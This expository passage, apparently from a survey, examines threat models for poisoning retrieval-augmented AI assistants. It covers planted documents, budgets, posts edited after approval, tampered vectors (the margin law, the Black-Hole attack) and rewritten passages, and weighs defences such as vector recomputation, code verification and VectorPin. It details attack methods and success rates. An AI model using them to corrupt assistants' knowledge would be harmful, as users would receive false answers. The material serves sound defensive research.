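The choice of attacks matters just as much for detectors. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out planted documents among genuine ones, it did not flag any genuine documents.

| Attack | Planted documents detected |
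|---|---|
| GCG (a string of optimised tokens) | 100% |
| DIGA (tokens chosen by trial and error) | 100% |
| Corpus Poisoning (token replacement using gradients) | 86.4% |
| MIRAGE | 2.6% |
| *PoisonedRAG* | 1.1% |

Testing this detector only on GCG and DIGA would have made it look perfect, but those attacks posed little threat even without it, because their documents almost never reached the top five on BioASQ. MIRAGE is not fully adaptive either. Its designers wanted fluent text because they expected filters to look for strange wording, but they did not tune it against this detector.

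Kerckhoffs' principle applies to defences as well as encoders. Many defences are described in public papers, so an attacker can test attacks on a copy. Static results still help estimate the risk from people who reuse published attack texts unchanged. To estimate the risk from more determined attackers, the operator needs an adaptive test like the one in *TriShieldRAG*.

### What "black-box" leaves out

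*ToxicRAG* is unusually careful with the term "black-box". It describes its setting as black-box with respect to the victim's components, but "not as knowledge-free". The attacker uses neither the system's internals nor its outputs, but knows each target question, chooses the wrong answer the system should give, and can add one document per question. The table compares this attacker with three others that researchers call black-box.

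| Study | Questions | Documents in the corpus | Answers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DenialRAG* | Exact wording and correct answer | Unknown | Never asks | Unknown |
| *ToxicRAG* | Exact wording | Unknown | Never asks | None tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Subject, but not wording | One genuine document, or a paraphrase of it | Never asks | Expects filters for odd wording |
| Zhao and colleagues | Exact wording and correct answer | Unknown, apart from what the assistant reveals | Six queries before the write, one after | Same texts replayed against each defence |

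The label also does not describe the corpus attacked. *ToxicRAG* reports success rates of 86–91% on NQ, but the test corpus held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones. On MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the rates were 61–63%. The datasets differ in other ways, so corpus size may not explain the whole gap. The paper warns against applying its main results to full collections. Like Logic Hijacking, the attack presents the false answer as an update to an older one. Zhao and colleagues' results on millions of passages suggest that this kind of text can also work at full scale, at least when it has the question as its title.

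### A forum member and a supplier

For the boiler company, it is more useful to fill in the four kinds of knowledge for each person who can write to the corpus than to call them all black-box attackers. Two of these people are the forum member and a boiler manufacturer that supplies manuals. (Anyone who takes over the manufacturer's account has much the same position.)

| Knowledge | Forum member | Supplier |
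|---|---|---|
| Questions | Common problems and typical wording, from years of forum threads; no access to the chat logs | Questions about its own boilers, from its own helpline; no access to the chat logs |
| Documents | The forum and the public manuals, but not the staff wiki | The same, plus its own manuals before publication |
| Answers | Can use the public assistant like any customer | Can do the same |
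| Defences | Not told, but can test some of them | May learn about intake checks when the company asks for a certain format or a signature |

Both can usually predict the wording of a simple question about the valve, and MIRAGE's results suggest that a close guess is often enough. The forum member can also learn about some intake checks by testing them. For example, if the company holds new posts back for a day, the member can discover this by posting something harmless and repeatedly asking the assistant about it.

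The supplier has a larger advantage because it writes the document that other text has to compete with. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the planted document had to compete with the genuine one, which stayed in the corpus. A forum post that gives a ten-year interval for the valve also competes with a manual that says five. If the supplier issues a new edition that says ten and the company deletes the old one, the corpus may no longer contain the correct interval. A filter that checks forum posts against the manual would then flag posts that give the correct interval as wrong.

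## Why do most threat models let the attacker add documents but change nothing afterwards?

The attackers in most studies can add documents to the corpus, but they cannot remove or change the existing documents or the rest of the system. They therefore cannot make a correct document disappear, as can happen when a boiler manufacturer's new manual replaces the old edition.

### The insertion-only model

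Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning as adding a set of texts to a corpus, and Zhao and colleagues and *ToxicRAG* use the same definition. If D is the original corpus, Γ the set of planted texts and B the attacker's budget, the corpus after the attack is

D′ = D ∪ Γ, with |Γ| ≤ B

and the assistant's answer to a question q is

a = G(s, q, R_k(q, D ∪ Γ))

This is the formula from *DenialRAG* with the system prompt s added and D ∪ Γ as the corpus. The attacker chooses only the added texts Γ. The operator chooses s, the language model G and the retriever R, and the customer types the query q. Each added text also creates an entry in the index, but the attacker never writes to the index directly. The operator's encoder E computes a vector for each new text d, and the index stores the pair (d, E(d)), so the attacker can influence the vector only through the wording of d.

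Being able only to add documents limits the attacker more than it may seem. Every genuine passage stays in the corpus and keeps its similarity to the question, so a planted text can push it out of the prompt only by outranking it. If the prompt holds k passages and each of the attacker's B texts fits into one chunk, at least k − B genuine passages still reach the prompt. With k = 5, one planted text leaves at least four genuine passages, while five may leave none. A long document could get around this limit if it is split into several chunks. Zhurekbay and colleagues cap their single document at 100 words, about the length of an ordinary chunk.

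### Counting the budget

Most studies count planted texts per target question, which doesn't show what share of the corpus is planted. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker may add one document per question, but the tests put the documents for all 100 questions into the same small corpus. On NQ, they made up 44–47% of it. In the full collection of about 2.7 million passages, they would make up 0.004%.

*EmoRAG* (2025) instead limits the attacker to less than 0.01% of the corpus. That allows 884 texts in MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, but only one in the boiler company's corpus if it has 20,000 chunks. *GuardRAG* (2026) and *InceptionRAG* (2026) require only that planted texts be far fewer than genuine ones. This limit is weak because five planted texts among 2.7 million genuine ones meet it and can still fill all five places in a prompt.

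An attacker's document budget can also depend on how many accounts they have. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, give the attacker N documents per target question, spread over S identities. They rely on an identity provider to stop one person from registering multiple identities. On a forum that asks only for an email address, S depends mainly on how many accounts the attacker is willing to create, so a limit on posts per account offers little protection.

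*Bounded Provisional Visibility* sets the attacker's share at between 0.1% and 5% of newly arriving documents. If the boiler forum produces 200 posts a day, the attacker plants between one post every five days and ten a day. At the higher rate, that is 3,650 posts in a year. A rate suits a growing corpus, but it doesn't limit the total number of planted documents.

#### One document or five

The attack in *PoisonedRAG* normally plants five texts for each question, and the system retrieves five passages, so the language model may see only planted texts. Zhurekbay and colleagues call this a stronger adversary than their own, and *ToxicRAG* treats an attacker who can plant only one text as a separate threat model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded for 34% of the NQ questions with one text. It succeeded for 97% with five texts in the original tests by Zou and colleagues,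 but the two teams used different language models.

The difference also matters for defences that look for agreement among passages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are malicious. If the system retrieves five documents, this assumption covers an attacker who plants one or two but not one who plants five. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) considers one to five planted documents in a retrieved set of ten, and five would violate *RAGSentinel*'s assumption because it is exactly half.

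Some attacks need more than one document. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) plants two that work together. One carries the harmful instructions, and the other discusses a legitimate subject in words that lie close to the first. With ordinary vector search, both reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks.

Planting more documents also gives the operator more chances to notice the attack. If a moderator has a 20% chance of spotting each planted post, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one rises from 20% with one post to 67% with five.

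### Three changes the model rules out

"No post-injection tampering" can exclude three quite different things.

| Change | What the system then contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revising an admitted document | A new text d′ with its own vector E(d′) | The forum member edits a post, and the crawler collects it again |
| Altering vectors or the index | The old text d with a vector other than E(d) | Somebody at the database host moves a post's vector next to the valve question's |
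| Rewriting a passage on its way to the prompt | An unchanged index, but a prompt with different text | An intruder in a cache changes "five years" to "ten years" |

*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies altered vectors. Its attacker chooses the vectors, but every text has to pass a content review. Fasolino studies rewritten passages and does not let the attacker change the index or influence which passages the retriever selects. In one of Fasolino's examples, somebody edits a document store in place. The text changes but is not encoded again, so the retriever still ranks it by its old vector. This differs from an edit to a forum post, which gets a new vector after the next crawl.

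Papers are often vague about whether the attacker can revise documents. The attackers in *ToxicRAG* and *InceptionRAG* cannot change benign documents, but this restriction does not cover their own posts. The attacker in *POISONCRAFT* (2025) can neither view nor modify anything already in the corpus. By contrast, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) lets the attacker "insert or modify" a limited number of documents, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses similar words to describe poisoning attacks in general.

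The table compares eight studies. "Not stated" means that the threat model neither allows nor forbids the change.

| Study | Budget | Revise an admitted document | Alter vectors or the index | Rewrite retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | One document of at most 100 words | No | No | No |
| *ToxicRAG* | One document per target question | Not benign ones; own documents not stated | No | Not stated |
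| Zhao and colleagues | One document | No, only one write | No | Not stated |
| *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* | A limited number | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Bounded Provisional Visibility* | 0.1–5% of new documents | Not stated, but may control an approved source | Cannot change visibility or provenance records | Not stated |
| Kumar and Sahaym | N per target question, across S identities | Yes | No, except by inserting documents | Not stated |
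| Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | No fixed number | No changes to the text | Yes, the vectors | Not stated |
| Fasolino | Up to three retrieved passages, no insertions | Only inside the operator's store | No | Yes |

Kumar and Sahaym's attacker can edit documents but can change the index only by insertion. These two rules are consistent only if each edited text goes through the operator's own intake again. Kumar and Sahaym's experiments show how useful an edit could be. When they deleted the copied question from the planted texts of *PoisonedRAG*, the system still retrieved 93% of them, and the share that got past RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19% to 76%. They made these changes before encoding the corpus, so the experiments don't test an attacker who revises a live post.

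### The case for excluding later changes

The operator owns the vectors, the index and the program that assembles the prompt, but not the text of forum posts. Zhurekbay and colleagues make the same distinction. Anyone with a forum account can add a post, but changing a stored vector takes a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a flaw in the database. Access controls and logs exist for those problems, and a company would need them even without an assistant.

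An attacker with that much access may not need poisoning. Someone who can rewrite passages between retrieval and the prompt can put the ten-year interval into any answer about the valve without writing a text that ranks well. The boiler company would learn little about the risk from its forum by measuring how often such an attacker succeeds.

Defences also depend on parts the attacker cannot change. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, new documents are searchable for a limited time and then hidden unless a verifier has approved them. If the attacker could edit the record of which documents are visible, the time limit would be useless, so the threat model excludes this. *RAGSentinel* similarly assumes the attacker cannot modify its filter.

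The exclusions also help researchers find out what caused a wrong answer. If an attacker could both plant texts and alter vectors, either could explain a high success rate. Fasolino also isolates the cause, by giving the language model the same retrieved passages twice, once clean and once altered, so that retrieval cannot explain a difference in the answers.

Part of the reason is convention. *GuardRAG* bases its threat model on earlier poisoning studies, and *Cordon-MAS* adopts the one that Hu and colleagues used for Confundo. Researchers also reuse attack texts. Kumar and Sahaym looked at 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used texts built using *PoisonedRAG*'s method. This reuse makes results easier to compare, but a test set made of a fixed corpus and a list of planted texts cannot represent a document that changes later.

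### The case against

The argument from ownership is weaker when another firm runs the database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several ways in which vector databases separate customers, from namespaces in managed services to row-level permissions in PostgreSQL. It warns that access rules on the source text do not protect the vectors, which need their own rules. *TriShieldRAG* notes that large vector databases are designed for many programs to write to them at once, and that the search library FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may change it. The software around the library has to enforce those restrictions.

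The operator might not notice a change either. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), the major vector databases don't appear to check by default where a stored vector came from, or to keep a tamper-evident record of later modifications. This claim supports the paper's own proposed defence, so it may be biased, but an operator can check it against the databases' default settings.

The argument that a powerful attacker doesn't need poisoning applies only to attackers with full control, but many positions give only partial control. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider signed "knowledge packs" that contain both texts and vectors. Publishers include the vectors because small devices are slow to compute them; a Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to encode 950 passages. A dishonest publisher whose texts must pass review cannot plant an obvious falsehood but can still use wrong vectors to choose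 which text ranks first. Because the vectors arrive with the texts, this requires no tampering after admission.

The encoder may also already be compromised at that point. In *DisarmRAG*, the attacker alters it before the operator downloads it. For one target question, training took 338 seconds and applying the change took about 2.5 seconds. The compromised encoder then stays fixed for the rest of the attack, as the insertion-only model requires.

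Finally, the operator fetches many live sources more than once, so the author of a page can change the text in the corpus without access to the operator's systems.

### A post approved on Monday and edited on Tuesday

On Monday the forum member posts that the pressure valve needs replacing every five years, which agrees with the manual. A moderator approves the post and the company's crawler copies it. On Tuesday the member changes "five" to "ten". On Wednesday the crawler collects the new version, and the encoder computes a vector for it.

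*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls this pattern split-view poisoning, because the content a program later downloads from an address differs from what the person who approved the address saw. Unlike an attacker on Wikipedia, the forum member controls the post for as long as they like, so they don't have to predict when the crawler will return.

Security researchers also call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a variant in which an AI agent checks a file or web page and then acts on an outdated copy. Here the system uses the current copy but relies on an approval given to an earlier version.

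#### Tampering or a second insertion?

Judged by access, Wednesday's version is a second insertion. The member used an ordinary forum account, and the operator's own programs fetched and encoded the text. But D ∪ Γ does not describe the result if the new version replaces the old one, because that removes an admitted text. A more general formula is

D′ = (D \ Δ) ∪ Γ

where D is now the corpus just before the crawl and Δ is the set of texts the crawl removes. For a forum post, Δ contains only the member's own earlier version. Little is lost, so "second insertion" is a fair description.

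On a shared page, Δ may contain text that someone else wrote. If a wiki article is the only page that gives the correct interval, changing "five" to "ten" plants the false statement and deletes the true one, which an insertion-only attacker cannot delete. *EmoRAG* and *InceptionRAG* both give Wikipedia edits as a realistic way to insert text, although the attacker in *InceptionRAG* is not allowed to modify benign documents. Even if an edit only adds a sentence, the next crawl will normally replace the old chunk with a new one.

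#### The budget

The operator's software determines how much of the budget the edits use. Suppose the member edits the post four times and the crawler visits after each edit.

| What the software does with a changed page | Texts from this post in the corpus | Versions admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the old version | 1 | 5 |
| Keeps every version | 5 | 5 |
| Skips addresses it already has | 1 (Monday's) | 1 |

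If the software replaces old versions of a post, the forum member never has more than one text in the corpus but can edit it after every crawl to target a different question. If the software keeps every version, the forum shows one post while the corpus holds five texts, the number the attacker adds in *PoisonedRAG*. Skipping addresses that have already been crawled stops the attack but also keeps out honest corrections.

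The number of versions admitted over a period therefore describes this attacker better than the number of documents. The rate in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* is close to this measure. The paper's system also records the source and version behind each vector, so the operator can withdraw one bad version or everything from a hijacked source.

#### Trial and error

With its single write, Zhao and colleagues' attack worked for 40% of the MS MARCO questions. If an attacker could replace a failed text twice and each attempt had an independent 40% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

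1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784

The attempts would probably not be independent, since if one text fails on a question, the next may fail too. But the attacker could learn from each failure if they could see the answers and write to the corpus again. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study cannot query the system, so repeated crawls would only let them revise their texts without knowing whether the earlier ones had worked.

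Kumar and Sahaym did test trial and error, though without a crawler. Their attacker could make up to 500 queries per document to find wording that got past the researchers' own filter, and 97.7% of the planted documents got past it. If each query required editing a forum post and waiting for a daily crawl, 500 queries would take more than 16 months. Using ten posts at a time would cut this to about seven weeks, but editing ten posts every day might make a moderator suspicious.

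Commercial search assistants can pick up changes much faster. Unlike the boiler company's index, they fetch pages when a user asks a question and keep copies for later. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) edited their own test pages and asked several of these services about them. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about 30 minutes after an edit, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated, so an attacker could easily think an edit had failed when its effect was only delayed.

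All three services also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer others. A forum member could therefore post a false interval, wait for a service to copy it, and then restore the correct one before a moderator looked. Other customers would still receive the false answer.

The boiler company can reduce the risk by using hashes to detect changed posts and sending each one back to a moderator. Six of the ten image datasets examined in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* adopted the integrity checks the researchers recommended.

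In the knowledge packs that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe, one signing key is enough to add a chunk, but changing an existing chunk requires signatures from several editors. The system therefore enforces the insertion-only model for anyone who holds only that key. The forum has no such rule, so the company would have to review each edited post as a new document and count it separately in the budget.

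## What happens when stored vectors or retrieved passages can be altered?

A valid signature on a knowledge pack shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers both the texts and the vectors, but it does not show that the encoder would produce each vector from its text. A dishonest publisher can attach a misleading vector to a harmless text and still sign the pair validly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the text-vector integrity gap.

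Suppose the boiler company's engineers use an offline assistant in cellars with no phone signal, and a distributor supplies the knowledge pack. Two of its passages are true and almost identical. One says to replace the pressure valve on model A every five years, and the other says to replace the valve on model B every ten. Somebody at the distributor changes the vector of the model B passage so that it lies closer to questions about model A. A reviewer who reads both passages will find nothing wrong, but an engineer who asks about model A may now get the ten-year passage first. The language model may or may not detect that the passage is about the wrong boiler.

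The attacker in this threat model has taken over the publisher's systems, holds a signing key, or can write to a vector database. They know the public encoder and, in the worst case, the exact question. They cannot change the software that checks the pack.

### The margin law

The device can test the vectors by encoding each text itself and comparing the results. It cannot insist on identical numbers, because computers round as they add, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many texts the encoder handles at once. The device therefore accepts a supplied vector ṽ if it is close enough to the vector v that the device computed:

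cos(ṽ, v) ≥ τ

Here τ is the tolerance. An accepted vector can point up to arccos τ away from the unaltered one, in a direction the attacker chooses.

Let θ_g be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the closest other passage. The correct passage ranks first, so θ_c is at least as large as θ_g. The difference is the question's angular margin:

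m = θ_c − θ_g

The attacker's best move is to turn the competing vector straight towards the question, which reduces its angle to θ_c − arccos τ (or to zero, if the tolerance allows more than θ_c). The competitor takes first place if this new angle is smaller than θ_g, which means that the attacker can hijack the question when

m < arccos τ

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. For example, if the model A passage is 20° from the engineer's question and the model B passage is 23° from it, the margin is 3°.

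| Tolerance | Angle it allows | Model B passage after the attack | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 20.44° | Model A |
| 0.998 | 3.62° | 19.38° | Model B |

A difference of 0.001 in the tolerance determines which interval the engineer sees first. This example assumes that the attacker alters only one vector. If they can also turn the correct passage's vector away from the question, the available angle doubles to about 5.1° at a tolerance of 0.999, and the attack succeeds at that tolerance too. The published figures also assume a single change, so they are conservative about what an attacker can do.

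For a set of questions Q, the share that an attacker could hijack is

HR(τ) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1[m(q) < arccos τ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the question's margin is smaller than the allowed angle and 0 otherwise. An operator can calculate the sum from unaltered vectors and a log of past questions, without running an attack. A simulated attack on 300 questions matched the predicted rates exactly, but this mainly checks the software, since the law follows from geometry.

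The rate counts every question that could be hijacked by changing one vector. The change needed may differ between questions, so one altered pack might not hijack them all at once. The rate also excludes questions for which the correct passage did not rank first before any change, which were 22–30% of the answerable questions in the main test.

### What each tolerance gives away

The main test used two public encoders and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The table also covers an attacker who does not know how the user will phrase the question, and so aims the vector at the average of other questions about the same passage.

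| Tolerance | Angle | Wording known, BGE-M3 | Wording known, MiniLM-L6 | Wording unknown, BGE-M3 | Wording unknown, MiniLM-L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

The tightest tolerance matches the rounding differences between two types of processor. Of five collections, ArguAna, a collection of arguments, had the largest share of questions exposed at this tolerance, 23 of 420 (5.5%). For 18 of those 23, the competing document was an exact copy of the correct one, so swapping the two does no harm. Excluding exact copies, at most 1.2% of questions in any collection were exposed. Near-copies, however, can do harm. The passages on models A and B differ by a few words, so their vectors would probably be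 close together, but one of them gives the wrong interval.

The loosest tolerance in the table comes from small devices that run the encoder with 8-bit integers to save time. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis encoded 1,745 passages with 8-bit integers and with floating-point arithmetic, then chose a threshold that about 99.9% of the honest vectors would pass. That threshold left 98–100% of questions exposed. They calibrated it for MiniLM-L6 with one program and one batch size, and applied it to BGE-M3 only for comparison. If the publisher and the device both used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the tolerance could be far tighter, so no operator has to accept exposure near 100%.

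Compressed databases are harder to check this way. To save memory, many store a short code in place of each vector, and the vector they reconstruct from the code is slightly wrong, so a check has to allow for that error. When the tolerance was just loose enough to accept every unaltered vector, storing each number in a vector in 8 bits left 2–15% of questions exposed, and storing it in 4 bits left 55–89% exposed. Product quantisation cuts a vector into pieces and stores, for each piece, the position of the most similar entry in a fixed list called a codebook. It left practically all questions exposed.

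These percentages come from the margin law, but the researchers also attacked a real index. They built a product-quantisation index of 57,638 financial documents with the search library FAISS and picked 60 target questions. For each question, they took an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and replaced its codes with ones that raised its score. All 60 altered documents passed the check, and 25% of them reached first place (95% confidence interval 16–37%). The search for codes was simple, so a better attack might move more of them to first place.

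### From ranking to answers

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the effect on answers by running a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a Raspberry Pi 5. For each of 100 questions, they added a note with the claim that the collection did not contain the requested information. They replaced the note's own vector, which would not have brought it into the prompt, with one chosen to do so, as far as the check allowed.

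| Condition | Note in the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Attack, tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Attack, tolerance 0.904 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the attack mostly turned correct answers into refusals. For an engineer in a cellar, a refusal is annoying but less dangerous than a false interval. The tolerance of 0.999 also worked much better here than the margin law might suggest, because the law applies to an attacker who can use whichever passage is already closest, while this attacker had to bring in one fixed note on an unrelated subject.

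### Vectors that match almost any question

An attacker who can write vectors into a database that does no checking is not restricted to small angles. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Black-Hole Attack, which places vectors near the average of the stored ones and then attaches harmful text to them. GASLITE also aims at an average, but its attacker has to find a text that produces the right vector, while the Black-Hole attacker writes the vector directly.

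The average is a good position for a malicious vector because, when vectors have hundreds of dimensions, it can be closer to a stored vector than any other stored vector is. If the stored vectors have a total variance of m₁, the squared distance from one of them to the average is about m₁, while the squared distance between two unrelated ones is about 2m₁. These distances vary little when there are many dimensions. The effect weakens in a large collection because some stored vectors will be close to each other by chance. The attackers therefore divided the vectors into more than 3,000 groups and placed malicious vectors at the average of each.

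When malicious vectors made up 1% of the database, at least one reached the top ten for 90–94% of HotpotQA questions, 70–80% of NQ questions and 46–72% of MS MARCO questions, in tests with three public encoders and exact search. The paper calls 1% a small number. On MS MARCO it is about 88,000 vectors, while the GASLITE attack used ten passages.

Li and colleagues consider some attackers who can export the stored vectors and others who can write to the database but not read it. Attackers without read access can use a copy of the public encoder to encode questions from other datasets, then place malicious vectors at averages of the resulting vectors. On HotpotQA, malicious vectors placed this way took 93% of the top-ten places, compared with 77% when the attacker had a full export. On MS MARCO, they took 39%, compared with 55%. The method succeeded on 10 of 14 datasets by the paper's standard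 of taking more than 30% of the places, and generally failed where questions and documents have similar vectors.

An attacker can also publish a poisoned collection with ready-made vectors and wait for someone to load it. The researchers altered local copies of three public collections, and in each one malicious vectors reached the top ten for more than 93% of questions. The F1 score of LongRAG, a question-answering system, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps. F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer.

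One defence runs sample searches and removes vectors that turn up suspiciously often. On HotpotQA, it cut the malicious share of the top ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had exported the database, but only from 93% to 92% when the attacker had used public questions. The defence took its sample searches from stored documents, while the vectors in the second attack lay close to questions.

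### Recomputing vectors and checking codes

The simplest reliable defence is to discard the supplied vectors and encode the texts again. The boiler company's website assistant already computes its own vectors for forum posts, although somebody at the database host could change them later. Li and colleagues agree that encoding everything again with a new model removes the malicious vectors, but they consider it impractical to do often. That depends on the size of the collection and the encoder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed 277 seconds to encode 57,638 documents with MiniLM-L6 on a laptop CPU. At that speed, the boiler company's 20,000 chunks would take about a minute and a half.

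Replacing the vectors silently repairs any tampering, so the company would not learn that its distributor or database host had altered something. To find out, it has to compare old and new before replacing them. For compressed databases, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose code-level verification:

1. The verifier encodes the text and converts its own vector into codes with the database's codebook.
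2. It marks a code as ambiguous if its own value lies so close to a boundary that honest rounding could have produced the neighbouring code.
3. It accepts the stored vector only if every code equals its own, or is the neighbouring code at a place it has marked.
4. It overwrites the accepted codes with its own.

Suppose a database rounds each number to one decimal place. The verifier computes 0.2499999, which rounds to 0.2, but the publisher's hardware computed 0.2500001, so the database contains 0.3. Because the verifier's value is so close to the rounding boundary at 0.25, it accepts the 0.3 and replaces it with 0.2. If the verifier had computed 0.22, it would have rejected the 0.3.

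A check requiring identical codes would have rejected about 9% of unaltered BGE-M3 vectors in 8-bit storage. Allowing for values within three millionths of a boundary accepted all of them, on both a desktop and an Apple laptop. An attacker who exploited every ambiguous code could then hijack at most 0.16% of questions, and the overwriting in step 4 prevents even that. The method caught all 60 altered documents in the FAISS attack. It works particularly well with coarse compression because small rounding errors rarely change a coarse code, whereas a tolerance is almost useless there.

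These results hold only if the codebook and the encoder's settings come from someone other than the party under inspection, each code belongs to the right text, and nobody alters the database after the check. The tests used simple indexes. Many large databases add a graph of links between vectors to speed up the search, and the text alone does not determine those links. The researchers are affiliated with securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area and funded the work, but they have published their code and data, so others can repeat the measurements.

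A false text passes all these checks if its vector was computed correctly from that text. For example, if the distributor's pack includes the false claim that model A's valve lasts ten years, the verifier will still find that the vector matches the text.

### Signing each vector

*VectorSmuggle* studies a different use of altered vectors. A dishonest employee hides data in them by making small changes, and an accomplice with access to the database's backups reads the data out. The paper first tests two standard anomaly detectors trained on clean vectors. They caught crude changes, such as adding the same offset to every vector, but did no better than chance on a small rotation of the vectors (AUC about 0.5). This held for five encoders and for a collection of 16,763 medical passages. Rotations that hid more data were detectable, with an AUC of about 0.92 at 256 bytes per vector.

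In another test, the attacker knew the detector and tailored the changes to evade it. One detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to zero, meaning it rated the altered vectors as more normal than the genuine ones. Such detectors may catch a careless attacker, but an operator cannot rely on them to show that vectors are intact.

The paper's proposed defence, VectorPin, gives each vector a signed record called a pin. The pin contains the names of the encoder and the signing key, the vector's length, the time, and cryptographic hashes of the source text and the vector. Anyone with the public key can check it. The software reports an invalid signature, a changed vector, a changed text and a wrong encoder as separate errors, so the operator can tell a possible attack from an outdated document. ThirdKey, which develops VectorPin, currently documents a second version with compatible software in three programming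 languages.

VectorPin protects a vector only after it is signed. An honest company that signs its vectors as soon as it computes them can later detect changes by the database host. But the dishonest distributor signs its own misleading vector, so the hash is correct and the pin is valid. ThirdKey acknowledges this limit, and also that VectorPin doesn't protect against stolen keys or texts altered before the encoder reads them.

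| Event | VectorPin | Recomputing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| The database host changes a stored vector | Detects it | Detects it, unless the change is within the tolerance |
| The host changes "five" to "ten" in the text but keeps the vector | Detects it | May miss it if the tolerance is loose |
| The publisher signs a misleading vector | Does not detect it | Detects it, unless the change is within the tolerance |
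| The publisher signs a false text with its honest vector | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |

A pin also does not show where its record belongs unless the operator adds an identifier for the record and the collection. Without one, the host could copy a text, its vector and its pin into another collection, and the pin would still be valid. A host could probably also restore last year's manual from a backup, since the pin the company signed for it then would still be valid. To catch this, the company would have to keep its own list of current versions.

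### Passages altered on the way to the prompt

The attacker in Fasolino's study rewrites passages after the system retrieves them, for example in a cache or in the program that prepares the prompt. The experiment measures what a language model does with the rewritten passages.

The collection consisted of 19,597 evidence sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ten longer passages that Fasolino wrote because many sentences were too short to answer a question. For each question, the system passed three passages to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. A program altered one, two or three passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting "not". Each run compared the answers from the original and altered passages.

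When Fasolino asked the program to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in 6% of runs, because most of the sentences contained no suitable number. The results are therefore grouped by the number of passages the program actually altered.

| Passages altered | Runs | Fooled | Altered detail appears in the answer | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
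| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "fooled" rate is the share of questions answered correctly from the original passages that the model then failed to answer correctly from the altered ones. Many of these failures were refusals. Even with all three passages altered, only 15.2% of answers contained the false detail. Across the whole experiment, the model also declined to commit to an answer in more than half of the responses that contained an altered detail. A refusal therefore does not show that the model detected the change.

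The rise from one altered passage to three is less certain than it looks. The rows contain different mixes of questions, because some passages had more that could be changed than others. With unaltered passages, the model declined 12.2% of the time over all questions but 31.3% of the time on the questions in the top row. The 95% interval for the bottom row is also wide, at 52–92%. The evidence of harm from a single altered passage is stronger, because each run compared two versions of the same prompt.

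An earlier version of this study had no true baseline, because a programming error always altered at least one passage. Fasolino corrected the error, repeated the experiment and withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of change. The model still repeated a false name or number more often than an inserted "not" (15.2% of runs compared with 1.1%), although the automatic test could miss some negations.

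For the boiler company, the number swap is the most relevant change. In the roughly nine runs where it altered all three passages, every answer contained a false number. That is far too few runs for a reliable rate, but it suggests that consistent changes may be more persuasive than a single one that contradicts the other passages. A careful intruder would change "five years" to "ten years" everywhere. Fasolino's questions also concerned well-known facts, whereas the model has probably never learned the interval for one boiler's valve. The model answered those questions correctly less often from unaltered passages (77.6%) than with no passages at all.

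VectorPin's hash of the source text could detect such a change, as long as the program that builds the prompt checks the passages just before adding them. If the database does the check instead and the intruder controls the cache between the database and that program, the altered text still reaches the model.

### What carries over from insertion-only studies

The findings of insertion-only studies that apply best to attacks on stored vectors or passages are those about the language model. A false passage in the prompt is the same input to the model whether an attacker planted it, moved its vector or rewrote it. Results that count only the cases where the planted text reached the prompt, such as Chen and colleagues' figures for MIRAGE, are therefore relevant to all three attacks. The rates are not interchangeable, because an attacker writes a planted text to persuade, whereas Fasolino's program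 made mechanical edits that sometimes contradicted the rest of the passage.

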